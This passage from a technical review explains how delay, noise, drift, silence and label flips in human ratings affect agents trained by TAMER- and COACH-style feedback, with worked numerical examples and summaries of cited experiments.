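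They set the interval to 2 seconds for a modified Bowling game and 1 second for two navigation games, because those values had worked best in preliminary trials on themselves. They then used the same values for 50 other people, even though they note that the delay varies with the person and the task.

Suppose a participant in a navigation game takes 1.6 seconds to respond, and the program shifts each rating back by 1 second. The rating is then assigned to a transition that occurred 0.6 seconds after the intended one. This makes little difference while the agent keeps doing the same thing, but a rating meant for a wrong turn may be assigned to a later action. Spreading the rating over several transitions would give the wrong turn part of the weight.

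There is some indirect evidence that this matters. Before training, the participants did a reflex test in which they clicked as soon as the screen turned from yellow to green. Those with faster reflexes tended to train better agents for Hide-and-Seek, the quicker of the two navigation games. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that these participants' ratings matched the intended actions more closely. That is plausible, but they may also be better at following a fast game.

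The real-time version of COACH, the method that adjusts the policy without a scorer, also shifts ratings by a fixed number of steps. It keeps several *eligibility traces*, running records of recent actions that fade at different speeds, and the trainer chooses one to set how much of the past a rating affects. The trainer knows what they meant by the rating, but choosing a trace gives them one more thing to think about during a fast task.

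### Measuring or learning the delay

A program could instead estimate the delay for each person. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) does this by averaging the time from the start of the most recent action to each rating. This worked tolerably for their robot, whose actions took 1.2 seconds, because most ratings arrived before the next action. It would fail in Bowling, where a new action starts every 0.05 seconds, because the estimate could never exceed 0.05 seconds, however long the trainer took to respond.

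Calibration doesn't have that weakness. In *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022), people marked laughter in videos, and the researchers inserted six examples whose start and end they had timed precisely. They then shifted each person's other labels by that person's average lag on these six. A trainer could similarly rate a few staged mistakes before a session, provided they take as long to judge as real ones.

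Research on emotion ratings has gone further in estimating delays from the ratings themselves. One method tries shifts between 0.04 and 10 seconds and keeps the one that makes predicted and actual ratings agree most closely. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) objects that such methods assume the same delay for every event, and proposes learning the alignment and the predictions together. However, the laughter study cites earlier work on emotion ratings in which a constant shift usually did as well as a fitted model of the delay.

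Another option is to learn the whole distribution of timing errors, as *Low-Latency State Space Voice Activity Detection with Robust Onset Time Evaluation* (2026) does for labels that mark where speech begins, using expectation maximisation (EM). The algorithm estimates how far off each label probably is, uses those estimates to update the distribution, and repeats. The method needed a small set of accurately timed labels for comparison. On average, the annotators marked speech too early, which a model of reaction times would not have predicted.

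EM could in principle work for a score predictor too. If the predictor currently gives one move an 8 and the next a 2, a rating of 8 probably refers to the first, so the algorithm could increase that move's weight and then refit both the predictor and the delay distribution. However, this could reinforce early mistakes, because the algorithm would assign each rating to the move whose predicted score already matches it best.

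Recent work on ratings of an agent's actions still tends to set the delay by hand. For instance, *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026) uses a 600-millisecond window for good/bad ratings of replayed navigation. The closest 2026 work on learning the timing deals with *corrections*, in which a person takes over from the agent instead of rating it. The timing problem is much the same, because the behaviour that prompted the takeover may have begun well before it.

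Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use 876 corrections from 120 people in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. In one model, they assume that the robot's behaviour gets better up to some hidden moment and then worse until the person intervenes. An EM-style procedure alternates between finding the most likely turning point in each recording and refitting the model of what the person values. The delay between the turning point and the intervention can differ from one correction to the next. But the method relies on a steady decline before each intervention, and an isolated bad action would not fit that pattern.

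In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) instead have the expert grade their own lateness after taking over a simulated car. The grades run from 1, for a minor mistake caught early, to 4, for a car that has crashed or can no longer be saved. The algorithm learns a cost for each action and adds the costs up over a stretch of driving. A stretch that led to an intervention should have a higher total than one that didn't, provided the expert was at least as tolerant of errors in the first case. This comparison doesn't directly constrain the cost of any single action, much as in TAMER's window loss. Treating all 30 steps before an intervention as bad worked poorly, probably because many of them were fine.

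On a simulated highway, cars trained this way crashed or left the permitted road in 34 per cent of runs. The figure was 58 per cent when the researchers replaced the expert's own grades with the level of lateness they had asked the expert to aim for. It was 85 per cent for a standard method that ignored the delay, although that method also lacked the other improvements. Even a rough grade from the person who was late seems to be quite informative, and the expert can give it after the session rather than interrupting it.

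## How noisy are people's ratings, and in what ways?

A rating may be wrong even when it is matched to the right transition. People press the wrong key, change their minds, use the scale in different ways, or don't respond at all. Having the same person rate the same behaviour twice is one way to measure part of this noise.

### Rating the same clips twice

In the button study, the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred, and Yu and colleagues didn't tell the workers. Three robotics researchers who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition. The table compares the workers' average agreement with themselves to that of someone who picks each option with equal probability.

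| Rating | What counts as agreement | Workers | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad | Same button | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the scale is about as consistent as the good/bad buttons if small mismatches count as agreement. But a tolerance of 2 points is generous on an 11-point scale. Any number from 5 to 9 counts as a repeat of a 7, and a 4 and a 6 count as agreement even though they lie on opposite sides of the midpoint. Someone who picks numbers from 6 to 10 at random would agree with themselves 76 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the workers did. The good/bad figure has a similar weakness, since someone who clicks "good" on a random 80 per cent of clips would agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time. We can't tell which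 kind of rating is more reliable without knowing how much of the scale each worker used.

The good/bad figure does give a rough noise rate. Suppose a worker has a fixed opinion of each clip and clicks the wrong button with probability ρ, independently each time. The two clicks agree if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − ρ)² + ρ² = 0.763

This gives ρ ≈ 0.14. The estimate counts changes of mind as errors and misses any mistake that a worker made both times.

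If errors on the 0 to 10 scale follow a bell curve, the three agreement figures imply a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5 points per rating. The estimate rises as the tolerance for agreement widens, so large disagreements are more common than a bell curve predicts. More than a fifth of repeat ratings differed from the first by at least 3 points.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, could compare ratings with a known right answer. Their participants trained a virtual dog to run toward rats that appeared at the edges of the screen. About 8.5 per cent of ratings were wrong among volunteers, one of whom admitted to mixing up the buttons, and 3.4 per cent were wrong in a study on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Both rates are below 14 per cent, probably in part because it is obvious whether the dog ran toward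 the rat, whereas a small arm movement can be hard to judge.

### Changes within a person and differences between people

Many workers in the button study also became more or less generous overall between the two passes. On the second pass, 48 of the 90 gave noticeably higher ratings on average and 26 gave noticeably lower ones. The change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 who used buttons and 27 of the 45 who used the scale. The test treated the two passes as unrelated samples even though they covered the same clips, so it probably missed some smaller changes. Each clip appeared only twice, so the data can't show whether a worker's standard kept changing or stabilized.

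Yu and colleagues then compared the ratings of every pair of workers in the same group. The ratings differed significantly in 58.1 per cent of pairs using buttons and 84.4 per cent of pairs using the scale. This test compares the overall distribution of ratings, not the ratings of individual clips. Two people who rank every clip identically would still count as different if one used mostly 6 to 10 and the other mostly 2 to 6.

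In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot's attempts at the card game Set. In Set, a player looks for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features, such as colour and shape. Everyone watched the same 34 attempts and scored each one from 1 to 10. Correct answers averaged 9.87, with very little variation. Scores for failures varied much more, because people had different ideas about partial credit.

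The researchers fitted a simple formula to each person's scores, using the number of correct cards and the number of features that obeyed the rules. On average, it explained 84 per cent of the variation. Scores depended significantly on only the cards for nine people, only the features for seven, and both for twenty. The average somewhat overstates the fit, because correct answers have the maximum on both counts and almost always scored near 10. But much of what would look like noise in the pooled scores came from people applying their own rules quite consistently. In simulations, some of these rules trained a model significantly better than others, although all were reasonable.

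Inconsistent ratings can still be informative. Yu and colleagues measured how well the workers' ratings followed three learning targets, including the advantage and the ranking of the available actions. Button and scale ratings did not differ significantly on any target (p ≥ 0.75). Groups of 45 might be too small to reveal a modest difference, but there was no sign that the less stable scale was a worse guide to good actions. Yu and colleagues address the instability with a filter called STEADY.

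### When the standard depends on the agent

People sometimes change their ratings deliberately, as when they praised or criticised the virtual dog's detour depending on how it had behaved before. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls such ratings *policy-dependent*. If people rate this way, there may be no fixed function H(s,a) for a scorer to learn.

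There is good evidence that the dog's history affected ratings, but weaker evidence for exactly how. Ratings from people whose dog had walked through the green cells differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Individual ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation above 20 points in every group. MacGlashan and colleagues had also told participants which kind of dog they had, and this may have encouraged participants to judge improvement.

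If a rater reports advantages, the same move can get opposite ratings as the arm's behavior changes, which is a problem for a scorer. Suppose moving the arm away from the button is worth 2, moving sideways 5 and moving toward it 8. While the arm nearly always moves away, a sideways move gets 5 − 2 = +3. Once the arm nearly always moves toward the button, a sideways move gets 5 − 8 = −3 and a move toward the button gets 0.

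At any one time, these ratings rank the moves correctly, because the rater subtracts the same number from each. The ranking can be wrong when the feedback buffer mixes early and late ratings. If the buffer holds an early +3 for the sideways move and a late 0 for the move toward the button, the scorer learns to prefer the sideways move.

### COACH

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, doesn't need a scorer. A common type of reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ as follows:

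Δθ = α · A^π(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes this choice more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Such algorithms normally estimate the advantage from rewards. COACH uses the person's rating, f, instead:

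Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

Praise makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the ratings are advantages, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons.

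MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case in which praise made TAMER abandon the right action. They taught the robot to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward. TAMER had added up the earlier presses, so it predicted a large reward for staying. The single press set a much lower target, which pulled that prediction below the one for driving forward.

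This failure depends partly on adding up presses. A scorer that treats each press as a separate rating of +1 wouldn't lower its prediction after another press, but it couldn't distinguish strong praise from weak. Because a designer of COACH did the training, the robot results don't show how well ordinary users would do with either method.

### Can a scorer keep up?

A scorer can also be refitted on recent ratings as the rater's standard changes. In the robot-arm example, the late ratings alone give 0 for moving toward the button and −3 for moving sideways, which is the right order. But if ratings arrive evenly, the last three minutes of a 15-minute session contain only a fifth of them. The agent may also make few mistakes by then, so the late ratings would include few examples of what to avoid.

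Another option is to add the time of the rating as an input, giving Ĥ(s,a,t). The scorer can then learn that a sideways move was rated good early on and bad later, and the agent can use the predictions for the latest time. But time is only a substitute for the agent's policy. The agent may improve faster or slower in another session, so the same t would correspond to a different standard.

Storing ratings creates a similar difficulty for COACH. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, combined COACH with a neural network and a buffer. They multiplied each stored action's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it, so an action whose probability has risen from 20 to 60 per cent counts three times as much. This accounts for the change in how often the agent would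 choose the action, but it doesn't update the rating, so an early +3 for a sideways move remains +3 even when the rater would now give it −3.

The method still worked on two tasks in Minecraft, with fewer than 100 ratings and 10 to 15 minutes of training. Two of the researchers gave the ratings, so they knew how the algorithm would use them.

### What does silence mean?

A trainer's silence may mean approval, disapproval or inattention. Loftin and colleagues classify trainers by whether they respond to more than half of correct actions and whether they respond to more than half of incorrect ones. The table gives the number of training sessions of each type among volunteers and in three Mechanical Turk studies.

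| Training style | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Volunteers | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually praise | Usually disapproval | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Usually praise | Usually silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually disapproval | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 | 10 |

The 227 volunteer sessions came from 105 people. An earlier paper by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, gives the same counts but labels them participants. Many volunteers came from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring mistakes is common, which probably explains much of the difference between the two columns. Replacing the picture of the dog with one of a robot made no significant difference to the styles people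 used.

Loftin and colleagues use three probabilities to work out what silence means. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they consider correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one they consider wrong with probability μ⁻. For a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, the probability of silence after a correct action is

0.95 · 0.1 + 0.05 · 0.9 = 0.14

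The same calculation gives a 0.86 probability of silence after a wrong action, about six times the probability after a correct one. For a punishment-focused trainer with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, the two probabilities swap too. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

The SABL algorithm uses this model to estimate which action the trainer wants in each situation. With a simulated reward-focused trainer, it needed 65 steps on average when it assumed the right style and 153 when it ignored silence. When it treated silence as approval, it failed in most runs. A second version, I-SABL, infers the trainer's style from situations where explicit ratings have already made the right action clear, and it needed 69 steps. With human volunteers, I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for the version that ignored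 silence.

TAMER ignores silent steps, which can leave a scorer with one-sided data. If a trainer only gives +1 for good actions, the scorer can reach zero error by predicting +1 for everything. Recording each silence as 0 would help with this trainer, and with one who only gives −1 for mistakes. But many trainers stop praising an action once the agent has learned it, and the zeros would then gradually cancel the earlier praise. In one of the volunteer studies, a simple averaging algorithm learned the task perfectly in 19 per cent of sessions when it recorded silence as 0 and in 17 per cent when it skipped silent steps.

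The meaning of silence can also change during a session. One volunteer ignored the dog's early mistakes because it was new to the task, then began to punish mistakes once it "had learned". At first silence after a mistake meant patience, but later it would have suggested that the action was fine.

### Fewer ratings, and more praise?

People often give fewer ratings as training goes on, perhaps because they get tired or because the agent has improved enough that they see little to comment on. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed a Tetris agent to choose worse moves when its trainer's ratings became less frequent. Trainers of this agent gave more ratings overall, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The result also suggests that a scorer gets more data when the agent plays badly than when it plays well.

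People's tendency to give praise, which causes the "positive circuits" problem, also appeared in an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal that Knox, Glass and colleagues cite. According to Loftin and colleagues, some of the reward people gave in that experiment was meant to encourage an action the agent hadn't taken yet. In those cases, a scorer that links each rating to a past transition would credit the wrong action.

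People don't always give more praise than criticism. In the Minecraft experiments, most ratings on one task were negative, and they came mainly at the start, when the agent was making many mistakes. With only two trainers, this is weak evidence about people in general, but it shows that the balance of praise and criticism can depend on how well the agent is doing. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating therefore wouldn't reliably remove a bias toward praise.

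### Six kinds of error

Lindner (2023) argues in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that most methods wrongly treat people as unbiased and equally noisy at all times. He recommends models in which feedback varies with the person, the context and time. For a score predictor, it is useful to divide these sources of variation slightly more finely.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Chance variation unrelated to the transition; for good/bad ratings, the same noise rate everywhere | A rater gives a clip an 8, then a 7 |
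| Constant bias | Every rating is too high or too low by the same amount | A rater adds 2 points to everything to be encouraging |
| Transition-dependent error | Ratings of certain states or actions tend to be wrong | A rater marks down a useful detour because its purpose isn't visible |
| Drift | The same person's standard changes over time | A sideways move earns praise early on and disapproval later |
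| Differences between raters | People apply different standards to the same behaviour | One person gives a near miss an 8 and another gives it a 3 |
| Missing ratings | Some transitions get no rating, often for reasons related to the behaviour | A trainer praises good actions and ignores mistakes |

Policy-dependent ratings count as drift here, although the rater may be following a consistent rule. Several kinds of error can affect the same rating. Asking people to rate the same clips twice helps measure random error and drift, but it doesn't reveal a constant bias or a mistake that the rater makes both times. Detecting those requires clean ratings, meaning ratings treated as correct, such as those from an expert audit.

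## What does squared-error regression learn from noisy ratings?

If the feedback buffer holds many ratings of the same action in the same state, squared-error regression learns their mean, because that prediction has the lowest squared error. Whether a rating error does lasting damage therefore depends on how it affects the mean.

### Why the average?

Suppose people rate one transition many times, and their ratings h vary around a mean μ. For any prediction p, the error p − h is the sum of p − μ and μ − h. Squaring that sum and averaging over the ratings gives

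E[(p − h)²] = (p − μ)² + 2(p − μ)·E[μ − h] + E[(μ − h)²]

The middle term is zero because μ − h averages zero, and the last term is the variance of the ratings. That leaves

E[(p − h)²] = (p − μ)² + Var(h)

Training can change only the prediction p, so expected squared error is lowest when p equals the mean rating μ. If three people rate a clip 8, 7 and 3, predicting the mean, 6, gives an average squared error of 4.67. Predicting the middle rating, 7, gives 5.67, because squaring heavily penalizes the 4-point miss on the rating of 3.

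No scorer can get an average squared error below the variance term on new ratings. In the button study, the random error in a 0 to 10 rating had a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.5 points, so even a perfect scorer would have an average squared error of about 1.2 to 2.3.

With Deep TAMER's delay weights, the best prediction is the weighted average of all the ratings paired with the transition, Σₖ wₖhₖ / Σₖ wₖ.

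In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) apply the same derivation to a loss that compares predicted ranks with rating classes. They conclude that training can recover the right order even if individual ratings often contradict it, as long as better behaviour gets a higher rating on average.

The result assumes plenty of data and a scorer flexible enough to match the average rating of every transition. The scorer b + w·x from the robot-arm example isn't that flexible. Its best fit to the ratings 8, 2 and 4 predicts 4.67 for the sideways move, and more ratings with the same averages wouldn't bring that down to 4. In practice, limited data is the bigger problem, because the same state rarely comes up twice. The network has to pool ratings of similar transitions, so it learns an average over them.

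### What averaging does to each kind of error

**Random error** mostly cancels when ratings are averaged. If one rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean of nine independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5. Errors cancel less well at the ends of the scale, because someone who means to give a 10 can only err downward. The average rating is therefore a little low for excellent behaviour and a little high for terrible behaviour.

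**A constant bias** survives in full. If a rater adds 2 points to everything, so does the scorer.

Under **drift**, the scorer learns a mixture of the old and new standards, in proportions that can differ between actions. For the rater who reports advantages, the rating for a sideways move went from +3 to −3, and the rating for a move toward the button went from +6 to 0. Suppose 80 per cent of the sideways ratings are early, but only 10 per cent of the ratings for moves toward the button are, because the arm rarely made that move at first. The scorer learns 0.8·3 − 0.2·3 = 1.8 for moving sideways and 0.1·6 + 0.9·0 = 0.6 for moving toward the button, which is the wrong order.

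**Differences between raters** also average out, but only if everyone rates a similar mix of behaviour. Suppose one rater is 2 points more generous than another. If they split every kind of clip evenly, all the predicted scores are 1 point higher than the stricter rater's. If the generous rater gets most of the sideways moves, those moves score up to 2 points too high relative to the rest. Assigning clips at random prevents this.

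**Missing ratings** are left out of the average. If an action turns out well 30 per cent of the time, its mean rating should be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. But suppose a reward-focused trainer rates 90 per cent of the good outcomes and only 10 per cent of the bad ones. The buffer then receives +1 on 27 per cent of occasions and −1 on 7 per cent, for an average of 0.20/0.34 = +0.59. The score has the wrong sign even though every rating the trainer gave was correct.

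### Flipped good/bad ratings

Code a good rating as +1 and a bad one as −1. Let m be the mean that a transition would have without mistakes, and suppose that each rating has the same probability e of being flipped. A flip turns m into −m, so the average becomes

(1 − e)·m + e·(−m) = (1 − 2e)·m

Every score shrinks toward zero by the same factor, which is 0.72 at the button study's rough noise rate of 14 per cent and 0.2 at a rate of 40 per cent. The scores keep their order as long as the noise rate e is below one half.

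Shrinkage does little harm when ratings are unlimited, but it makes learning harder when they are limited, because the scorer has to detect a smaller difference through the same amount of scatter. Suppose an action is plainly good and we go by the majority of its ratings. At a noise rate of 14 per cent, the majority of five ratings is right about 98 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, it takes about a hundred ratings to reach the same accuracy, and the majority of 25 is right only 85 per cent of the time.

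People may also make one mistake more often than the other. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a study of good/bad feedback on language-model responses, use a formula that covers this. Let e₊ be the probability that a good rating gets recorded as bad, and e₋ the probability that a bad one gets recorded as good. If the true share of good ratings is q, the observed share is

(1 − e₊ − e₋)·q + e₋

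On the −1 to +1 scale, this turns m into (1 − e₊ − e₋)·m + (e₋ − e₊). A lenient rater with e₊ = 0.05 and e₋ = 0.25 produces scores of 0.7m + 0.2. These scores still rank actions in the right order, but an action whose true score is 0 gets +0.2.

A loss that keeps transitions in the right order may still put scorers in the wrong order, which matters when choosing between two trained models. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) calls a loss "order-preserving" if, at moderate noise, the scorer that does better on clean labels also does better on noisy ones. Squared error is not order-preserving. Suppose the correct label for every action in a test set is +1, but 30 per cent of the labels are flipped to −1. A scorer that correctly predicts 1 has an average squared error of 1.2 on the noisy labels, while one that shrinks its predictions to 0.4 has a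 lower error of 0.84, even though it is less accurate.

### When the noise rate depends on the transition

Suppose the arm can go around an obstacle or push past it. Going around is better, but its purpose is hard to see, so people often rate it too low.

| Action | True mean | Noise rate | Factor (1 − 2e) | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Push past | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

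The scorer now ranks the worse action higher. More ratings would only make this wrong order more certain, because 0.10 and 0.24 are the true averages of what people recorded. With the other numbers unchanged, the order reverses once the detour's noise rate passes 26 per cent, so the rate doesn't have to be as extreme as 40 per cent.

Even with this noise, squared-error regression preserves the sign of every score if every noise rate is below one half, because every factor 1 − 2e is then positive. Both actions in the table, for example, correctly remain above zero. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves the more general result that a method which learns to separate good from bad on such noisy labels can also do so on clean ones. Knowing the sign helps an agent that only has to avoid bad actions, but not one that has to pick the best.

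The same paper proves that the full order is also preserved under a broad range of noise that varies between examples. One sufficient condition is that people make fewer mistakes on clearer cases, so that the noise rate never rises as m moves away from zero. The values for hard cases then shrink the most, but they were already closest to zero, so the order doesn't change. This condition seems reasonable for slips and hesitation, but it is a poor description of hidden purposes and misleading appearances, where people misjudge the better action more often.

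Numerical ratings have the same weakness. If raters underrate the detour by 2 points on average, the scorer learns the lower rating and ranks the detour below any alternative that is worse by less than 2 points. The next section covers methods for estimating and correcting such biases.

### Replaying a rating doesn't make it more reliable

Averaging reduces noise only when the ratings are independent. If a rater gave a sideways move a 4 by mistake instead of a 5, drawing that rating from the buffer a hundred times gives a hundred 4s. Replay brings the prediction closer to the stored ratings, which is useful while the scorer is still far from them, but it adds no information about the person's real opinion. Pairing one rating with many transitions doesn't reduce the noise either. In Bowling, each rating went to about 76 transitions, so one mistaken rating produced about 76 wrong targets.

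*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) compared learning from an unlimited supply of new ratings with learning from a capped number. A scripted teacher rated an agent's actions +1 or −1 by checking them against an expert policy, and the researchers flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the ratings at random. The agent learned with Deep COACH, the version of COACH with a neural network and a buffer. In Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a rod upright, it still learned at 40 per cent noise, though slowly, if the teacher kept giving new ratings. When the number of ratings was capped, performance fell sharply and the agent lost some of what it had learned. Results were similar in a simulated moon landing. In a third task, finding a key and opening a door, the average return at 40 per cent noise reached about 0.4 with unlimited ratings and about 0.2 with a cap.

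The capped agents had fewer ratings in total and reused them more, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. COACH also has no score predictor, but the researchers tested Deep TAMER on Cart Pole too. With limited ratings, its performance also degraded badly at 30 per cent noise.

### Memorising mistakes

The amount of noise that gets into the scorer depends on how many parameters it has. In ordinary regression theory, when a weighted sum with k weights is fitted to n ratings of variance σ², noise adds an average variance of σ²·k/n to the predictions for the rated transitions. With 22 weights and 1,000 ratings, that is about 2 per cent of the variance of a single rating, because each weight is estimated from many ratings.

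The trainable part of Deep TAMER's network had about 2,000 parameters for roughly 1,000 ratings, and a network that large may be able to match every stored rating, mistakes included. Its training error can then fall to zero, well below σ², the variance of the ratings around their true averages, which is a sign that it has memorised noise. If someone rates the same clips again, a network that has memorised the first ratings will have an expected squared error of 2σ² on the new ones, because the mistakes in both sets count, while a network that had learned the true averages would have an expected squared error of σ².

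The usual precaution is early stopping. The programmer sets some ratings aside, trains on the rest, and regularly checks the error on the held-out ratings. That error typically falls while the network learns patterns shared by many transitions, then rises as it starts to fit mistakes in individual ratings. Metz and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes through the data but stopped after five passes without improvement.

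Holding out whole episodes is safer than holding out randomly chosen transitions. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical and often share a rating, so a random split would put copies of the same rating mistake in both the training and held-out sets. The network could memorise the mistake during training and appear to predict it correctly on the held-out data.

Early stopping can't detect a mistake that the held-out ratings share. If people consistently mark down the detour, they also do so in the held-out episodes, and the scorer with the lowest held-out error has learned to mark it down.

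An experiment by Pan and colleagues illustrates the difference. They took three collections of rated language-model responses, reduced the ratings to good or bad, and flipped some of these labels with probabilities that depended on the response. They then trained a scorer on the noisy labels, without correcting for the noise, and tested it on clean labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the clean labels that the scorer explains. Always predicting the average clean label gives an R² of zero.

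| Dataset | R² on clean labels | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.107 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.122 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.086 |

Pan and colleagues attribute the failure on HelpSteer to memorised noise. Memorisation may have contributed, but they used early stopping for every method, with held-out labels that had the same kind of noise. A shift in the average label could produce a negative R² on its own. The two HelpSteer figures imply that about 90% of the clean labels belong to one class. If that class is "good" (coded as 1, with "bad" as 0) and a fifth of the labels in each class are flipped, the average label drops from 0.9 to 0.74. A scorer that predicts 0.74 for everything would then have an R² of −0.28 against the clean labels without having memorised anything. The other two datasets are more evenly balanced, so flips move their averages less,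 and the uncorrected scorer did better on both.

### Drawing equal numbers of good and bad ratings

In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm proposes a skill, such as picking something up at a certain spot. A person rates the proposal, and a scorer learns the ratings by squared error. Early in training, most of what an agent does is bad, so a random batch may contain hardly any good examples. The researchers therefore drew equal numbers of good and bad ratings for each batch, which they expected to speed up learning.

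Balanced batches also change the average rating that the scorer learns. Let π be the share of good ratings in the buffer. If a fraction q of a transition's ratings are good, its odds of a good rating are q/(1 − q), and balanced sampling multiplies those odds by (1 − π)/π. When one rating in ten is good, the multiplier is 9. A transition that people rate good half the time is then rated good in nine out of ten of its appearances in the batches, and the scorer learns +0.8 instead of 0.

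If people always agree about an action, q is 0 or 1, so the odds stay at zero or infinity and nothing changes. The distortion appears where ratings conflict, so noise makes it worse. If 5 per cent of the rated actions are truly good and people press the wrong button 14 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of the recorded ratings will be good, most of them by mistake.

| True quality of action | Score with ordinary batches | Score with balanced batches |
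|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.72 | +0.93 |
| Bad | −0.72 | −0.14 |

Bad actions now look almost neutral. The scores still rank actions correctly, because multiplying all the odds by the same number preserves their order. But π rises as the agent improves, so the meaning of a score changes even if the rater's standard stays the same. An action with the same share of good ratings as the whole buffer always scores zero, however good or bad the buffer is.

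Kharyal and colleagues' method also builds each batch by taking one example from each rating class. Their noise analysis leaves out the randomness from this sampling, so their result about averages doesn't cover the effect described here.

### When do the size and zero point matter?

*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) points out that TAMER doesn't combine the scores with an environment reward. Its choices depend only on the order of the scores, so a constant flip rate, a constant bias and balanced batches all leave them unchanged once the scorer has enough data.

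The size of the predicted ratings matters when the agent chooses partly at random. Hiranaka and colleagues' robot, for instance, learns to maximise the predicted rating plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. With a bonus of fixed weight α and a short list of actions, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Ĥ/α), where Ĥ is the predicted rating. Suppose α = 0.5 and there are two actions whose correct ratings are +1 and −1. The agent picks the better one 98 per cent of the time if the predictions are accurate, but only 69 per cent of the time if a 40 per cent noise rate has shrunk them to +0.2 and −0.2.

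This shrinkage also matters when the agent adds the score to an environment reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 0.5 more environment reward than the safe route, and people's true mean ratings are −0.5 for the shortcut and +0.5 for the safe route. The totals are 0 and 0.5, so the agent should take the safe route. A noise rate of 30 per cent shrinks the ratings to −0.2 and +0.2. The shortcut now totals 0.3 and the safe route 0.2, so the agent takes the shortcut, although the scorer still ranks the two correctly.

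If the agent adds up scores over time, a shifted zero point makes the "positive circuits" problem worse. The lenient rater above adds 0.2 to every step, or 4 points over twenty steps.

Some training methods rescale the scores automatically. For agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, Metz and colleagues subtracted a running average from the predicted rewards and divided the result by the rewards' standard deviation, which cancels uniform shrinkage. Their agents trained with SAC, another algorithm, received the predictions unchanged.

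### Tests with artificial noise

Metz and colleagues added noise to simulated ratings in six tasks where a simulated body has to run, hop or swim. They rated 10,000 recorded segments from 1 to 10 based on environment reward, then replaced each rating with a random draw from a bell curve centred on it and cut off at 1 and 10. The curve's standard deviation was 10β points, where β is the noise level.

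Cutting off the noise distribution at the ends of the rating scale pulls the average ratings toward the middle, because noise can then only lower a true 10 and raise a true 1. The effect is large at the noise levels shown in the learning curves.

| Noise level β | Average rating for a true 1 | Average rating for a true 10 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
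| 0.25 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

A noise level of 0.1 is closest to the workers' random error in the button study, so the higher levels are far noisier than those workers were.

As the noise increased, the scorers' predictions generally agreed less with the true environment reward. In two of the tasks, scorers trained on ratings or comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on "descriptions", which give a value for a group of similar states and actions. The agents trained on these scorers often still performed surprisingly well. Swimmer was more sensitive to noise than Hopper or HalfCheetah. In a few cases, moderate noise improved the agent, and Metz and colleagues suggest that this is because noise keeps the scorer from relying on tiny differences between similar segments.

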